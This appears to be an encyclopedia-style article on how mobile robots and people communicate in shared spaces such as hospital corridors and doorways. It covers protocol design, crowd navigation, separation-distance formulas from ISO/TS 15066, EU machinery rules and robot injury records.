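# Communication protocols for robots and people in shared spaces

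## Shared spaces and what a protocol consists of

A communication protocol for robots and people is a set of rules for messages between an autonomous robot and the people around it. Such protocols matter in shared spaces, where robots and people move at the same time with no barrier between them, such as warehouse floors, hospital corridors, museums and pavements. Researchers in robotics, psychology and safety engineering study how a robot can show what it is about to do, how a person can tell it to wait or go ahead, and whether safety requires either.

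An encounter at a doorway illustrates most of the problem. A delivery robot carrying medicines along a hospital corridor turns towards the door of a ward as a nurse is about to leave through it. The doorway is wide enough for only one of them. Each is about three metres away, so at an ordinary walking pace the nurse has a little over two seconds before she reaches it.

If either the nurse or the robot goes first and the other waits, the delay is short. If both go, they block each other or collide. If both wait, nobody moves and the medicines arrive late. The right move for each depends on what the other does, so neither can be sure of it alone. The nurse needs to find out whether the robot has detected her, whether it is coming through this door or going past it, and whether it will stop. The robot's software has to estimate whether she is coming out or only standing near the door, and whether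 she will wait. It also matters whether she is pulling a bed, because then a two-second pause will be too short.

Roboticists use this meeting as a standard test. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists narrow doorways and blind corners among the scenarios for testing robots that move among people.

### From fenced cells to corridors

For decades, industrial robots worked apart from people. *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction* (Onnasch and Roesler, 2020) dates the first industrial robot to 1962, in a Ford factory in Canton, and notes that the early generations worked behind fences for safety and efficiency. Because of this separation, robots and people did not need a protocol for meeting at a doorway.

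Amazon kept its earlier warehouse robots in caged-off areas, as Mui reported in *The Amazon robots are here* (2022). In 2022 it announced Proteus, a wheeled robot that moves carts of packages and steers around employees. Amazon wrote at the time that it had historically been difficult to put robots safely in the same space as people. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026), Proteus runs at 25 sites in the United States, but only in dock areas, moving carts of up to nearly 400 kg. A version that can cross whole warehouse floors is due in Europe in the first half of 2027.

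Robot deployment is further along in hospitals and on pavements. Diligent Robotics (2026) says more than 25 American hospitals use Moxi, its one-armed robot with drawers, to deliver medicines and laboratory samples. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that the fleet had made more than 1.25 million deliveries by January 2026. Diligent's parent company, Serve Robotics, has put more than 2,000 delivery robots on American streets. In December 2026 it expanded to three neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*.

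### Coexistence, cooperation, collaboration

Researchers have names for the different degrees of interaction between robots and people. In coexistence, they use the same space without working on a common task. In cooperation, they have a common task but do their parts separately. In collaboration, they work jointly on one object. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) gives an example of each: robots that transport goods in a warehouse while people pack, a production line on which a robot and a worker handle the same object in turn, and a robot that hands a person an object or helps to carry it.

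*Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021) notes that writers don't define these terms precisely or uniformly, and that some treat cooperation and collaboration as synonyms. Onnasch and Roesler report a scheme by Schmidtler and colleagues in which physical contact distinguishes collaboration. Definitions of coexistence differ little, and European machinery law uses the word in much the same sense.

At the doorway the nurse and the robot are coexisting, because she wants to leave the room and has no part in the delivery. If the medicines are for her patient and she takes them from the drawer a few minutes later, the two are then cooperating. If the robot's arm held out a tray and she took hold of it, they would be collaborating.

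*The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* describes coexistence as work in the same environment "without mutual interference". Even if their tasks do not interfere, a robot and a nurse can still need the same square metre of floor at the same moment. They also have a harder time predicting each other's next move than collaborators do. Two parties carrying a table both know where it is going, but the nurse may have no idea where the robot is going. Robots and people who work separately therefore need at least as much information about each other as those who work together.

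### Operators and bystanders

An operator is someone who is trained to work with the robot or is responsible for it. The nurses described in WHYY's *'I'm mesmerized'* are operators. At Christiana Hospital in Delaware, they send the robot Moxi on errands through a touchpad on its chest and open its drawers with their badges. A man visiting his sister on the same ward is a bystander because he is near the robot but has no training and no role in its task. Onnasch and Roesler trace the bystander's role to a framework by Scholtz, in which the person shares only the space with the robot. A bystander still needs a mental picture of the robot and its actions to avoid a collision.

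Operators are trained on particular messages and can know as little as a bystander about the rest. A nurse who has learned to open the robot's drawers may not have been taught what it does at a door, so in the doorway example she may know little more than the visitor would.

Bystanders can't be trained in advance, because nobody knows who they are until they arrive. A hospital can train its staff, but not its future visitors or a patient who is still drowsy from an anaesthetic. Children meet hospital robots too, as a nursing executive at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles said in CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. On the street, there would be too many people to train anyway, since Serve's robots work in areas with about three million people.

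Some people will learn the protocol by watching, but slowly. Researchers who walked beside delivery robots on crowded city streets for *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) saw almost no one stop or show interest in the robot. At one site, pedestrians casually opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. *Walking with Robots* (2026) collects earlier observations of children who played with a robot's sensors and of passers-by in Tallinn who helped robots stuck in the snow. Designers can't rely on bystanders to interfere or to help, because bystanders haven't agreed to behave in any particular way.

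### The five parts at the doorway

A message is content that one party conveys to another, such as "I will wait". A channel is the physical means that carries it, such as motion, light, sound, text or radio. One message can travel on several channels, so a robot can convey that it will wait by stopping short of a door, showing a sign or playing a recorded sentence. A protocol is a set of agreed rules with five parts: a vocabulary (which messages the parties send), an encoding (what form the messages take), timing (when the parties send them), acknowledgement (how the parties acknowledge them) and behaviour on failure (what happens if a message fails).

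The vocabulary is the list of messages each side can send. The robot at the doorway could use four: "I have detected you", "I will wait", "I am coming through" and "I am stuck". The nurse needs at least "go ahead" and "stop". Choosing the list is harder than it looks. In crowded halls, Moxi says, "Pardon me. May I get to that spot please?" People can learn from this where the robot is going but not what it will do if nobody moves, which matters more to the nurse. A reason for waiting would be a separate message of a different kind, an explanation.

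The encoding gives each message a physical form. Problems arise when a form fits two messages, or none. A robot that has stopped to let a nurse pass looks exactly like one that has stopped because its software has lost track of its position. When a nurse at Christiana asked Moxi whether it had a delivery for her, the robot answered with a chirp, "Meep", which a listener can take as a yes only because she expects a delivery. Motion can also be an encoding if the robot shapes its path so that an onlooker can tell early where it is heading. Roboticists call this legible motion.

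A protocol's timing determines when a message must be sent, and a corridor experiment shows how little leeway there can be. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes an attempt to stop a robot and a person from stepping aside into each other's way, as two people often do. The researchers built a hallway 17.5 metres long and 1.85 metres wide out of cubicle furniture and fitted a robot with LED turn signals. The robot always moved to its left, against people's habit of keeping right. It began the turn when the person was 2.75 metres away, a distance chosen to leave the person too little room to change path. Participants could therefore get out of the way only if they responded to the light before the robot turned. The robot stopped if it came within one metre of the person. The nurse and the robot, each three metres from the door, start about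 six metres apart. If both move at a walking pace, the gap shrinks to 2.75 metres in little more than a second, so "I will wait" has to reach her almost as soon as she comes into view.

An acknowledgement confirms to the sender that the message has arrived. Suppose the robot stops and shows "I will wait", and the nurse steps into the doorway. The robot's software might count the step as her acknowledgement, but she would have taken it even if she had never looked at the robot. The mistake is harmless here because she goes first either way. It would be dangerous if the robot had shown "I am coming through", because a nurse who keeps walking may be disputing the robot's turn or may not have noticed the message. Acknowledgement is therefore most needed for messages that ask people to give something up, such as their turn.

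The same gap exists when a person signals to a robot. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) includes a test in which a person and a robot come to a complete stop at a crossing, and the person then waves a hand along the robot's path to let it go first. The robot acknowledges the wave by moving off, but if it stays put, the person cannot tell whether its cameras missed the gesture or its path is blocked.

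Behaviour on failure covers messages that are lost, misread or unanswered. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) simulates the same one-person doorway. The robot starts to reverse just before it would collide with the person and keeps reversing until the doorway is free. This fallback works even with a nurse who has received no message, but it comes late and needs clear floor behind the robot. A robot that moves empty hospital beds, such as the one NEURA Robotics launched in September 2026 according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026), could not back out of a ward door as easily.

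Sometimes a robot fails and the person near it cannot tell why. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) describes ten trials in which a person held a door open for a robot while an obstacle stood on its approach. In nine, the software classified the door as open, and the robot skipped pressing the door button. In the other, the safety margin that the software drew around the obstacle extended across the threshold, and the robot found no path through. The person holding the door would have seen only that the robot did not come. A protocol therefore needs a way for the robot to signal "I am stuck". Even in the nine successes, the software had to recognise only that the door was open. A person holding a door is also offering to let the robot through, and a robot can drive through without registering that offer.

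### A protocol that one end has never read

Engineers took the technical sense of "protocol" from computer networking, where all five parts are easier. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the internet's traffic, the receiving computer acknowledges data by returning the number of the next byte it expects. If no acknowledgement arrives before the sender's timer runs out, the sender transmits the data again. This works because programmers wrote the software at both ends to the same published specification. An unexpected message counts as an error, and the specification defines how to handle it.

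When the other party is the nurse, the specification governs only the robot. The robot's designers can write rules for it but can only predict what a person will probably do. The agreement that a protocol requires by definition therefore comes mostly from custom. People use glances and small shifts of the body to negotiate who goes through a doorway first, as the World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* points out, and robots currently lack those cues.

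Custom is an unreliable specification because robots and people may follow different customs. The World Economic Forum's article describes the current default as robots giving priority to people, except when they cross a road. But people often give way to robots. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) found that walkers prefer to let a robot pass even when they would likely have been first. In the street study of 2026, people consistently gave way, and the robots rarely made the first move. If a robot programmed to yield meets a nurse who also tends to yield, both will wait at the door, each following its own custom, until one sends a message that the other understands.

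Ordinary language removes part of the difficulty because it supplies a vocabulary and an encoding that most people already know. Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024) argue in *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* that operators and bystanders do not have to learn technical commands when a robot has a command of ordinary language. Designers still have to specify timing, acknowledgement and behaviour on failure, and a spoken sentence takes up much of the nurse's two seconds.

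The survey by Hunt and colleagues separates messages from people to robots, from robots to people, and from robots to one another, and the word "protocol" covers all of these. If the ward has a powered door, the robot may open it by radio, using a network protocol in the full sense, with a specification that both devices follow. Two robots that need the same doorway also communicate through a network protocol. The World Economic Forum's article suggests that robots could broadcast their priority, destination and cargo and settle the right of way at once. It also raises the question of what would stop a company from programming its robots to exaggerate their priority. Fleets from different makers need common data standards for such exchanges. The nurse has no radio and receives none of these messages. From here on, "protocol" alone means one for communication between a robot and a person.

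## Is communication a precondition for safe coexistence?

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, call advanced communication protocols "critical to enable the coexistence of autonomous robots with humans". In their view a robot needs two mechanisms: one that estimates what people are thinking, and one that presents the robot's own plans in a form people can easily follow. They don't set the argument out step by step, and their main example is a robot that fetches drinks for its owner at home. Filled in so that it also covers a hospital corridor, the argument runs like this:

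1. People and robots in one space have to predict each other.
2. People cannot predict robots the way they predict other people, because they do not share a body, background knowledge or context with them.
3. A robot that makes up for this only by avoiding people and stopping is either unsafe or useless.
4. So the robot has to inform people about itself and understand what they are doing.

The remark about bodies, background and context comes directly from Sakai and Nagai. The claim about avoiding and stopping does not, but the argument depends on it, because a robot that could be both safe and useful while silent would not need to inform anyone.

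### Do people and robots have to predict each other?

The fullest case for mutual prediction comes from research on teamwork. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) defines joint activity as an extended set of actions by people coordinating with each other, and names four requirements for it. Participants must enter into a "Basic Compact", a mostly tacit agreement to work together and repair misunderstandings. They must be able to predict one another's actions, and to redirect one another when conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let each make sense of the others' signals.

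These requirements can apply to the nurse in the doorway and the delivery robot even though they aren't working together. Klein and colleagues also apply them to drivers on a highway, who have no common task. Each driver wants only a safe journey but gives up some short-term advantage to follow the rules of the road. A driver who breaks those rules to rush someone to hospital may switch on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the car is no longer predictable. The nurse and the robot need a similarly limited compact, that they won't both enter the doorway at once. Each needs to predict the other only a few seconds ahead. The nurse also needs a way to redirect the robot, such as a raised hand, and enough common ground to know what it means when the robot stops.

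Members of skilled teams learn to predict one another by working together for a long time. Klein and colleagues observe that organisations with high staff turnover use explicit procedures instead. A visitor who meets a robot in a hospital has no experience of working with it and no procedure to follow.

The theory describes what coordination takes, but it does not show that safety requires coordination, because one party can do all the adapting. Suppose the robot tracks the nurse, its software allows for her walking in any direction at any moment, and it keeps far enough away to stop in time. She then doesn't need to predict anything about the robot to stay unhurt, and the robot's prediction of her can be as crude as a maximum walking speed. The two must predict each other to get through the doorway without delay. Caution on one side may be enough to avoid injury, although the nurse will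 only walk out in front of the robot if she expects it to stay where it is.

Coordination also takes time and energy, since it involves signalling, monitoring and making oneself predictable. Klein and colleagues list limiting this effort as one of their ten challenges. On a busy ward, a robot that announced every turn to every passer-by would take up a good deal of attention, mostly from people who were not going to be in its way.

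### Are robots harder to predict than people?

Sakai and Nagai argue that people rarely need to ask one another "What are you going to do?" because a shared type of body, background knowledge and context usually make the answer plain. With a robot, the answer remains unclear. Klein and colleagues similarly observe that people often work out what a teammate is thinking from how they would think themselves, and that this usually fails with machines. They cite airline pilots, who often wondered what the most highly automated flight-management systems were doing, why, and what they would do next. Those pilots were trained operators, and an untrained visitor has much less knowledge to rely on.

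Still, a machine with an unfamiliar body can be predictable. Lifts and trams look even less like people than a delivery robot does, yet almost everyone manages to step around them because they do so few things. Klein and colleagues note that people readily hand tasks to simple, deterministic mechanisms with a transparent design but are reluctant to trust complex ones. They add that making a machine more adaptable may also make it less predictable. A robot that always keeps to the right-hand wall and always stops for people would be easier to anticipate than a cleverer one that takes the quickest route through gaps between them.

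Designers can therefore simplify a robot's behaviour instead of having it announce complicated behaviour. Sakai and Nagai describe planning research based on the idea that a robot has nothing to explain if it plans as people would expect. They object that robots have different bodies and abilities from people, so their plans cannot always match human expectations. This is convincing for a household robot that heads for the pantry when its owner expects it to go to the refrigerator. But in a corridor, where the robot can do little except drive, slow down, turn and stop, a fixed routine might cover most encounters. The premise that safe coexistence requires communication is sound for robots that adapt their behaviour but much weaker for robots that don't.

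### The freezing robot problem

The best evidence that a silent, cautious robot is useless comes from crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem". Once a robot's surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, its planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive moves, even though a workable path usually exists.

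The failure begins with how the software forecasts movement. It measures each person's position and speed and projects them forward, and the forecast gets vaguer with every step into the future. A common starting point is the Kalman filter, a method that here assumes each person will keep walking at the same velocity, apart from random changes. It represents the region where a person may be by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which it updates at each step as

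$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t\,A^{\top} + F\,W\,F^{\top}$$

The matrix $A$ carries the current estimate forward, $W$ is the size of the random changes in pace, and $F$ converts those changes into changes in position and speed. Because the second term is added at every step, the region keeps growing until a new measurement arrives. With several people nearby, the regions soon overlap and cover the floor, leaving no path with an acceptable risk of collision.

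Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that forecasting each person's path more accurately is not enough to get a robot through a crowd. Even with perfect forecasts, three people approaching shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap between them, so the robot would have to go around the whole group. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot ran into a wall while trying to make way. People get through such groups because the others shift a little to let them pass. The planner wrongly treated everyone's path as fixed, whatever the robot did.

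Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together. In the method, called interacting Gaussian processes, the probability of a complete set of paths is

$$p(f^{(R)}, f \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\psi(f^{(R)}, f)\prod_{i} p(f^{(i)} \mid z^{(i)}_{1:t})$$

Here $f^{(R)}$ is the robot's path, $f$ stands for the paths of all the people, $z_{1:t}$ is the sensor measurements so far, and $Z$ scales the total probability to one. The product runs over the robot and every person, and on its own it would describe a crowd in which each ignores the others. The function $\psi$ adds mutual avoidance. For each pair at each moment it contributes a factor $1 - \alpha e^{-d/2h^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness counts. The factor is near 1 for a pair far apart and falls to $1-\alpha$ if they would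 collide. Sets of paths in which everyone moves over slightly are therefore likely. The software picks the most likely set, the robot takes the next step of its path in that set, and the calculation starts again with new measurements.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports 488 runs of a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, carried out over about three months. The robot had to travel six metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which also accounted for where people might be heading. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A simpler, widely used type of planner, which only reacts to nearby obstacles,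 failed above 0.55 people per square metre, or about eleven people in the 20-square-metre test area.

Avoidance alone does fail in a dense crowd, but the robot got through without lights or phrases to ask for room. It moved as if people would make room, and they mostly did. They had to notice it first, though. The robot's original body, a low platform with a laptop on top and a camera about 90 centimetres up, was nearly invisible to diners once the density passed 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. This kind of cooperation seems to require the robot to communicate at least its presence, which its body can do. The robot may also have done somewhat better than it would have alone, because an operator had to stay within a few metres for safety, and Trautman and colleagues think this probably influenced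 the crowd.

Other researchers have reduced freezing without relying on cooperation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where the robot would get stuck or be in people's way and steers it around that zone. In difficult scenarios, it cut the rate of freezing by more than 80 per cent. *L2B* (2020) argues that very congested spaces remain hard to get through despite such progress, and proposes a robot that can address the pedestrians around it to clear a path. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an earlier system in which the robot could move, speak, draw in its arm or touch people lightly. It got out of freezes, and people's impression of it improved. Communication is one of several ways to reduce freezing, and its advantage is probably greatest where the robot has no other route, as in a corridor filled by two people walking abreast.

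### Safety without messages

Many safety engineers would say that a silent robot need not be unsafe. Engineers can make a robot safe around people who know nothing about it, and in 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published a technical specification for doing so, ISO/TS 15066, written mainly for robot arms. Two of its methods are directly relevant to whether safe coexistence requires communication.

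Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it harmless. The specification sets maximum forces and pressures for each part of the body, and engineers restrict the robot's speed so that a collision stays below them. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), engineers usually measure the expected forces before the robot goes into service, then often hold it to the lowest speed required at any position in the workspace. That makes it slow even when nobody is near. A heavy robot that relies on force limits may have to move very slowly, because a loaded cart of 400 kg moving at 1 m/s has 200 joules of kinetic energy, sixteen times as much as at a quarter of that speed.

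Speed and separation monitoring prevents the robot from touching anyone while it is moving. It must always remain at least the protective separation distance away, which is the distance it needs to come to a halt before a person walking towards it can reach it. The specification gives this as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ how far it travels while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm reaching ahead of the body. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, rewrite the first three terms using speeds and times:

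$$S_p = (v_r + v_h)\,t_{\text{react}} + \left(\tfrac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right)t_{\text{stop}} + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The robot's average speed during braking is $v_r/2$ because it slows steadily to zero, but the calculation uses the person's full speed $v_h$ because she may not slow down.

Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, and a person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The gap between them shrinks by $2.6 \times 0.1 = 0.26$ metres while the robot reacts and by $2.1 \times 0.4 = 0.84$ metres while it brakes. The robot must therefore start to react when the person is at least 1.10 metres away, before any allowances. The person's walking accounts for 0.80 metres of this distance and the robot's movement for 0.30.

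Engineers have to assume a speed of 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s at distances under half a metre, when their sensors cannot measure how fast a person is moving. They don't know what the person intends, so they plan for the worst case, which requires more floor space. Better sensors can reduce some of that extra space without any message. If the system could tell that the person was standing still, the same robot would need only 0.30 metres, plus a margin in case she started to walk.

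Real equipment may be slower than in this example. A prototype that Podgorelec and colleagues built around a laser scanner took 0.4 seconds to sense and process a scene, and they allowed 0.512 seconds for stopping. They added 0.1 metres for reach and 0.1 metres for uncertainty about the person's position. At the speeds in the example, these values give a separation distance of about 2.3 metres.

Such distances are hard to keep in a narrow corridor. The experimental hallway with the turn signals was 1.85 metres wide. If a robot 0.6 metres wide keeps to one wall and a person 0.5 metres wide keeps to the other, they pass 0.75 metres apart. Although the robot is not driving towards her, she could step sideways and cover 0.80 metres in the half second it needs to react and stop. The robot therefore has to slow down or stop whenever someone comes by. If it is 0.8 metres long and stands still from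 the moment she is 1.1 metres in front until she is 1.1 metres behind, she has to walk three metres, which takes about two seconds at an ordinary pace. With ten people a minute, the robot would stand still for a third of the time, and with thirty a minute, evenly spaced, it would never move. With a separation distance of 2.3 metres, about fifteen people a minute would be enough to stop it altogether.

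Slowing down disrupts traffic less than stopping. At half the speed and with equally hard braking, the robot in the example can stop in 0.3 seconds. The person could step only 0.48 metres sideways in that time, so the robot could pass her slowly. Bricher and Müller combine the two methods in a framework where a camera system tracks the distance to a person and the robot slows to a force-limited speed when the person comes close, so it rarely has to stop. In a screwing task with a robot arm, this shortened the work cycle by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety technology. The framework is a feasibility study, not a certified safety system, but it shows that engineers can still make silent robots more useful.

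European law also ranks protection above information. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery requires manufacturers, in section 1.1.2 of its Annex III, to apply three principles in order. They must first eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks through design, then take protective measures against the risks that remain, and finally inform users of any that are left. A manufacturer may therefore not use a flashing light in place of a sensor that could have stopped the robot. The order makes particular sense in shared spaces, because the information reaches *users*, and bystanders have never seen the instructions.

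The regulation does give messages a protective role in one situation, but only as a fallback. Before a machine starts, the operator must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning by sound or light, and anyone exposed must have time to leave or to prevent the start.

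### What stopping does not solve

The engineering case is strong, but it relies on the sensors detecting everyone. Podgorelec and colleagues documented twelve trials in which their robot arm moved towards a person at 0.2 m/s. The arm never hit anyone, but in three trials it stopped closer than the required distance. In two of those, the person was reaching towards the robot with his hands, and the scanner detected them too late or not at all. They also mention a case from the validation protocol in which a person approached at about 1.6 m/s and the system passed only six of ten attempts. A person who knew what the robot was about to do could have made up for some of these misses, but so could a faster scanner.

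When a robot stops to keep its separation distance, the stop alone also does not show the nurse whether it is waiting for her or about to set off again. The robot should stay still while she is within that distance, so her uncertainty delays her but does not endanger her. The risk returns when the robot next moves. European rules allow a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stoppage, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. If she has meanwhile put her hand on the robot's drawer, her safety depends on whether the sensors have detected it. A light that showed the robot was about to move would give her a chance to pull her hand away even if the sensors had missed it.

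For some robots, stopping is a hazard. European rules normally require a machine to cut power to its motors once it has stopped. A machine that needs power to hold its position may keep it on, but must then monitor and maintain the stop. A two-legged robot, such as the humanoid Digit 5, has to keep balancing while standing still, and if it loses power it may fall on the person it stopped for. People near such a robot have reason to want a warning, but they have at least as much reason to want a wider separation distance, and a warning does not help a patient who cannot walk.

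The argument for communication that seems hardest to answer with engineering alone concerns how people behave over months. If a robot stops every time someone comes near, staff may learn to walk straight in front of it, prop a door open to get it out of the way, or ask a technician to make its sensors less sensitive. The machinery regulation requires that protective devices "not be easy to by-pass", evidently in anticipation of such behaviour. A robot that signalled its direction might need to stop less often, since people could keep clear of its path. Communication could plausibly improve safety in this indirect way, but evidence is needed on how often staff defeat the safeguards of mobile robots and whether signals reduce it. Signals can also make people less safe if they come to trust them more than their own eyes.

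### What accident records reveal

If misread behaviour were a common cause of injuries, communication would matter for safety regardless of the safety formulas. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of injury claims. It covers 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved only medical care or at most a week off work. About three quarters of the claims involved robot arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58 per cent of the injuries. Another 21 per cent came from overexertion and similar strains, such as those from lifting robot parts, and no message from a robot would have prevented these.

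For each claim, the reviewers read a narrative of one to three sentences and recorded whether the robot was mobile or fixed, whether it was in a collaborative application, whether it was in a cage and whether it had power. They did not record whether the worker had expected the movement, which would have been useful to know in one of their examples. A worker reached underneath an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. He may have believed that the vehicle would stay still. A warning before it moved might have prevented the injury. A switch that he could reach without putting his hand by the wheel might also have prevented it, and the European order of measures puts that kind of remedy first.

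Severe accidents are fewer. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) identified 77 in reports to the American workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly resulting in amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly resulting in broken legs and feet. Suresh and colleagues take this study as evidence of gaps in the protection provided by guards and collision-avoidance systems.

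OSHAcademy, a safety training provider, teaches that the greatest human error is made when people become so familiar with a robot's repeated motions that they assume they know how it will move next. It gives no figures, but if this is right, the people at risk are operators who predict too confidently, and a signal that the robot's plan has just changed may help them more than a general statement of the plan. *Robotics in the Workplace*, from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, lists unexpected contact among the emerging risks of robots near people, along with distraction from other hazards and mental stress from distrust of the robot. More signals might reduce unexpected contact but add to the distraction.

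These records contain little information about bystanders in any case. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents to robot operators in Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Three quarters of the Ohio claims also came from manufacturing. Hospital visitors and pedestrians don't file workers' compensation claims, so the Ohio data would not include their injuries. It is therefore still unknown how often surprise or a misread movement contributes to injuries. The first step towards finding out would be for reviewers of such narratives to record these factors.

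### Safety, useful work and acceptance

Sakai and Nagai's claim runs together three things that communication might be necessary for, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The case for communication as a precondition is weak if safety means avoiding injury. A robot does not need to communicate if it senses people reliably, keeps the separation distance or stays below the force limits, and can stop without falling over. Communication becomes a safety measure when one of those conditions fails, for example when a robot starts up and nobody can oversee it. Even then, European manufacturers must first try to reduce the risk through design and protective measures. Accident data could change this assessment if they showed that many injured people had misread a robot that was working as intended.

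The claim about useful work has better support, but only for certain places. In an open hall with few people, silent avoidance works. In dense crowds, narrow corridors and doorways, the robot doesn't have room to keep its separation distance, so it gets through only if people make way. The cafeteria trials show that it has to rely on their cooperation, but not that it needs lights or speech to get it, since a visible body and a steady course were enough there. At the doorway, the nurse and the robot cannot both shift a little to one side, so one of them has to wait, and each has to find out which. The robot also has to learn something about her intentions, which it can often do from its cameras without her sending any message.

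Sakai and Nagai's most direct argument is about acceptance. They write that a robot that cannot answer its user's questions can lead to distrust, a major psychological barrier to continued use. They then call explanation the urgent first step, which is a further claim that needs its own defence. They support the link with trust by reasoning rather than by experiment, and they have in mind an owner who chose the robot and can stop using it. The European rules point in a similar direction for workplaces, since they require manufacturers to prevent psychological stress from machines as well as dangerous contact, including where people and machines merely coexist. Bystanders may be less demanding. Pedestrians in the street study of delivery robots showed little interest in the machines but gave way to them. They may have accepted the robots, or they may have found it less trouble to step aside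 than to find out what the robot would do.

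## What a robot must tell the people around it

A robot that always stops in time may not need to communicate to avoid injuring anyone, but people in a doorway or narrow corridor still need some information from it to get past. Designers have to decide what information to give before they choose a light or phrase to communicate it. A robot can convey six kinds of content, not counting the reasons for its actions, which later sections cover.

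A robot's state is its present condition, such as working, idle or faulty. Its awareness is what its sensors have detected about the people nearby, which it can report with a message such as "I have detected you". Its intent is its next move and the goal of that move. Its limits and uncertainty are what it cannot do or cannot determine. Limits are lasting, such as a scanner's inability to detect anything near the floor, whereas uncertainty may pass within a second, for example when the software cannot yet tell whether someone is coming out of a room. A request for help asks a person to do something the robot cannot do for itself. Priority is whether the robot will yield or expects to go first.

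Intent and priority are easy to confuse. "I am going into this ward" shows the nurse where the robot is heading, but not whether it will let her out first. Similarly, "I am stuck" describes a state and leaves her to guess whether she should do anything about it. At the doorway, each missing message can lead her into a different mistake:

| Content | Message at the doorway | What the nurse may wrongly do without it |
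|---|---|---|
| State | "I am out of order" | Wait for a robot that is not going to move |
| Awareness | "I have detected you" | Assume the robot has detected her when it has not, and step out in front of it |
| Intent | "I am going into this ward" | Stand aside for a robot that is only driving past, or stop to talk in the doorway it needs |
| Limits and uncertainty | "I cannot detect objects near the floor" | Push a drip stand out ahead of her, expecting the robot to keep clear of its base |
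| Request for help | "Please move the trolley in front of me" | Walk round the robot and leave it blocking the door |
| Priority | "I will wait for you" | Wait for the robot while it waits for her |

Most of these mistakes only waste time. The mistakes about awareness and limits could end in a collision, because in both cases she expects the robot to detect something it has missed. Messages are a poor way to prevent this. A robot that has not detected her cannot tell her so. She could only notice that its usual signal was missing, and a visitor would not know to expect one. The manufacturer knows about the scanner's blind spot in advance and could print a warning on the robot, but a second scanner would protect more people.

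### Three frameworks

Researchers have sorted these messages in several ways, partly because they had different recipients in mind. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and extracted 172 separate messages. Of these, 93 conveyed motion, meaning what the robot will do next. Another 39 conveyed state, which for them includes what the robot has perceived around it, and 27 gave instructions, such as asking someone to open a door. The other 13 only drew attention to the robot. Pascher and colleagues add that people busy with their own work often need such a prompt before they will notice any other message. Little of this research concerns strangers, since only 23 of the messages were for bystanders, while 94 were for observers who supervise a robot.

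*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a model for military operators of autonomous machines. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next, and the model has a level of information to support each. Level 1 is the machine's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 is the outcome it predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the prediction. The model's main addition is the predicted outcome. A robot could convey that it is about to enter the ward and that it will probably block the door for twenty seconds. Chen and colleagues do not expect more information to always raise trust, because an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

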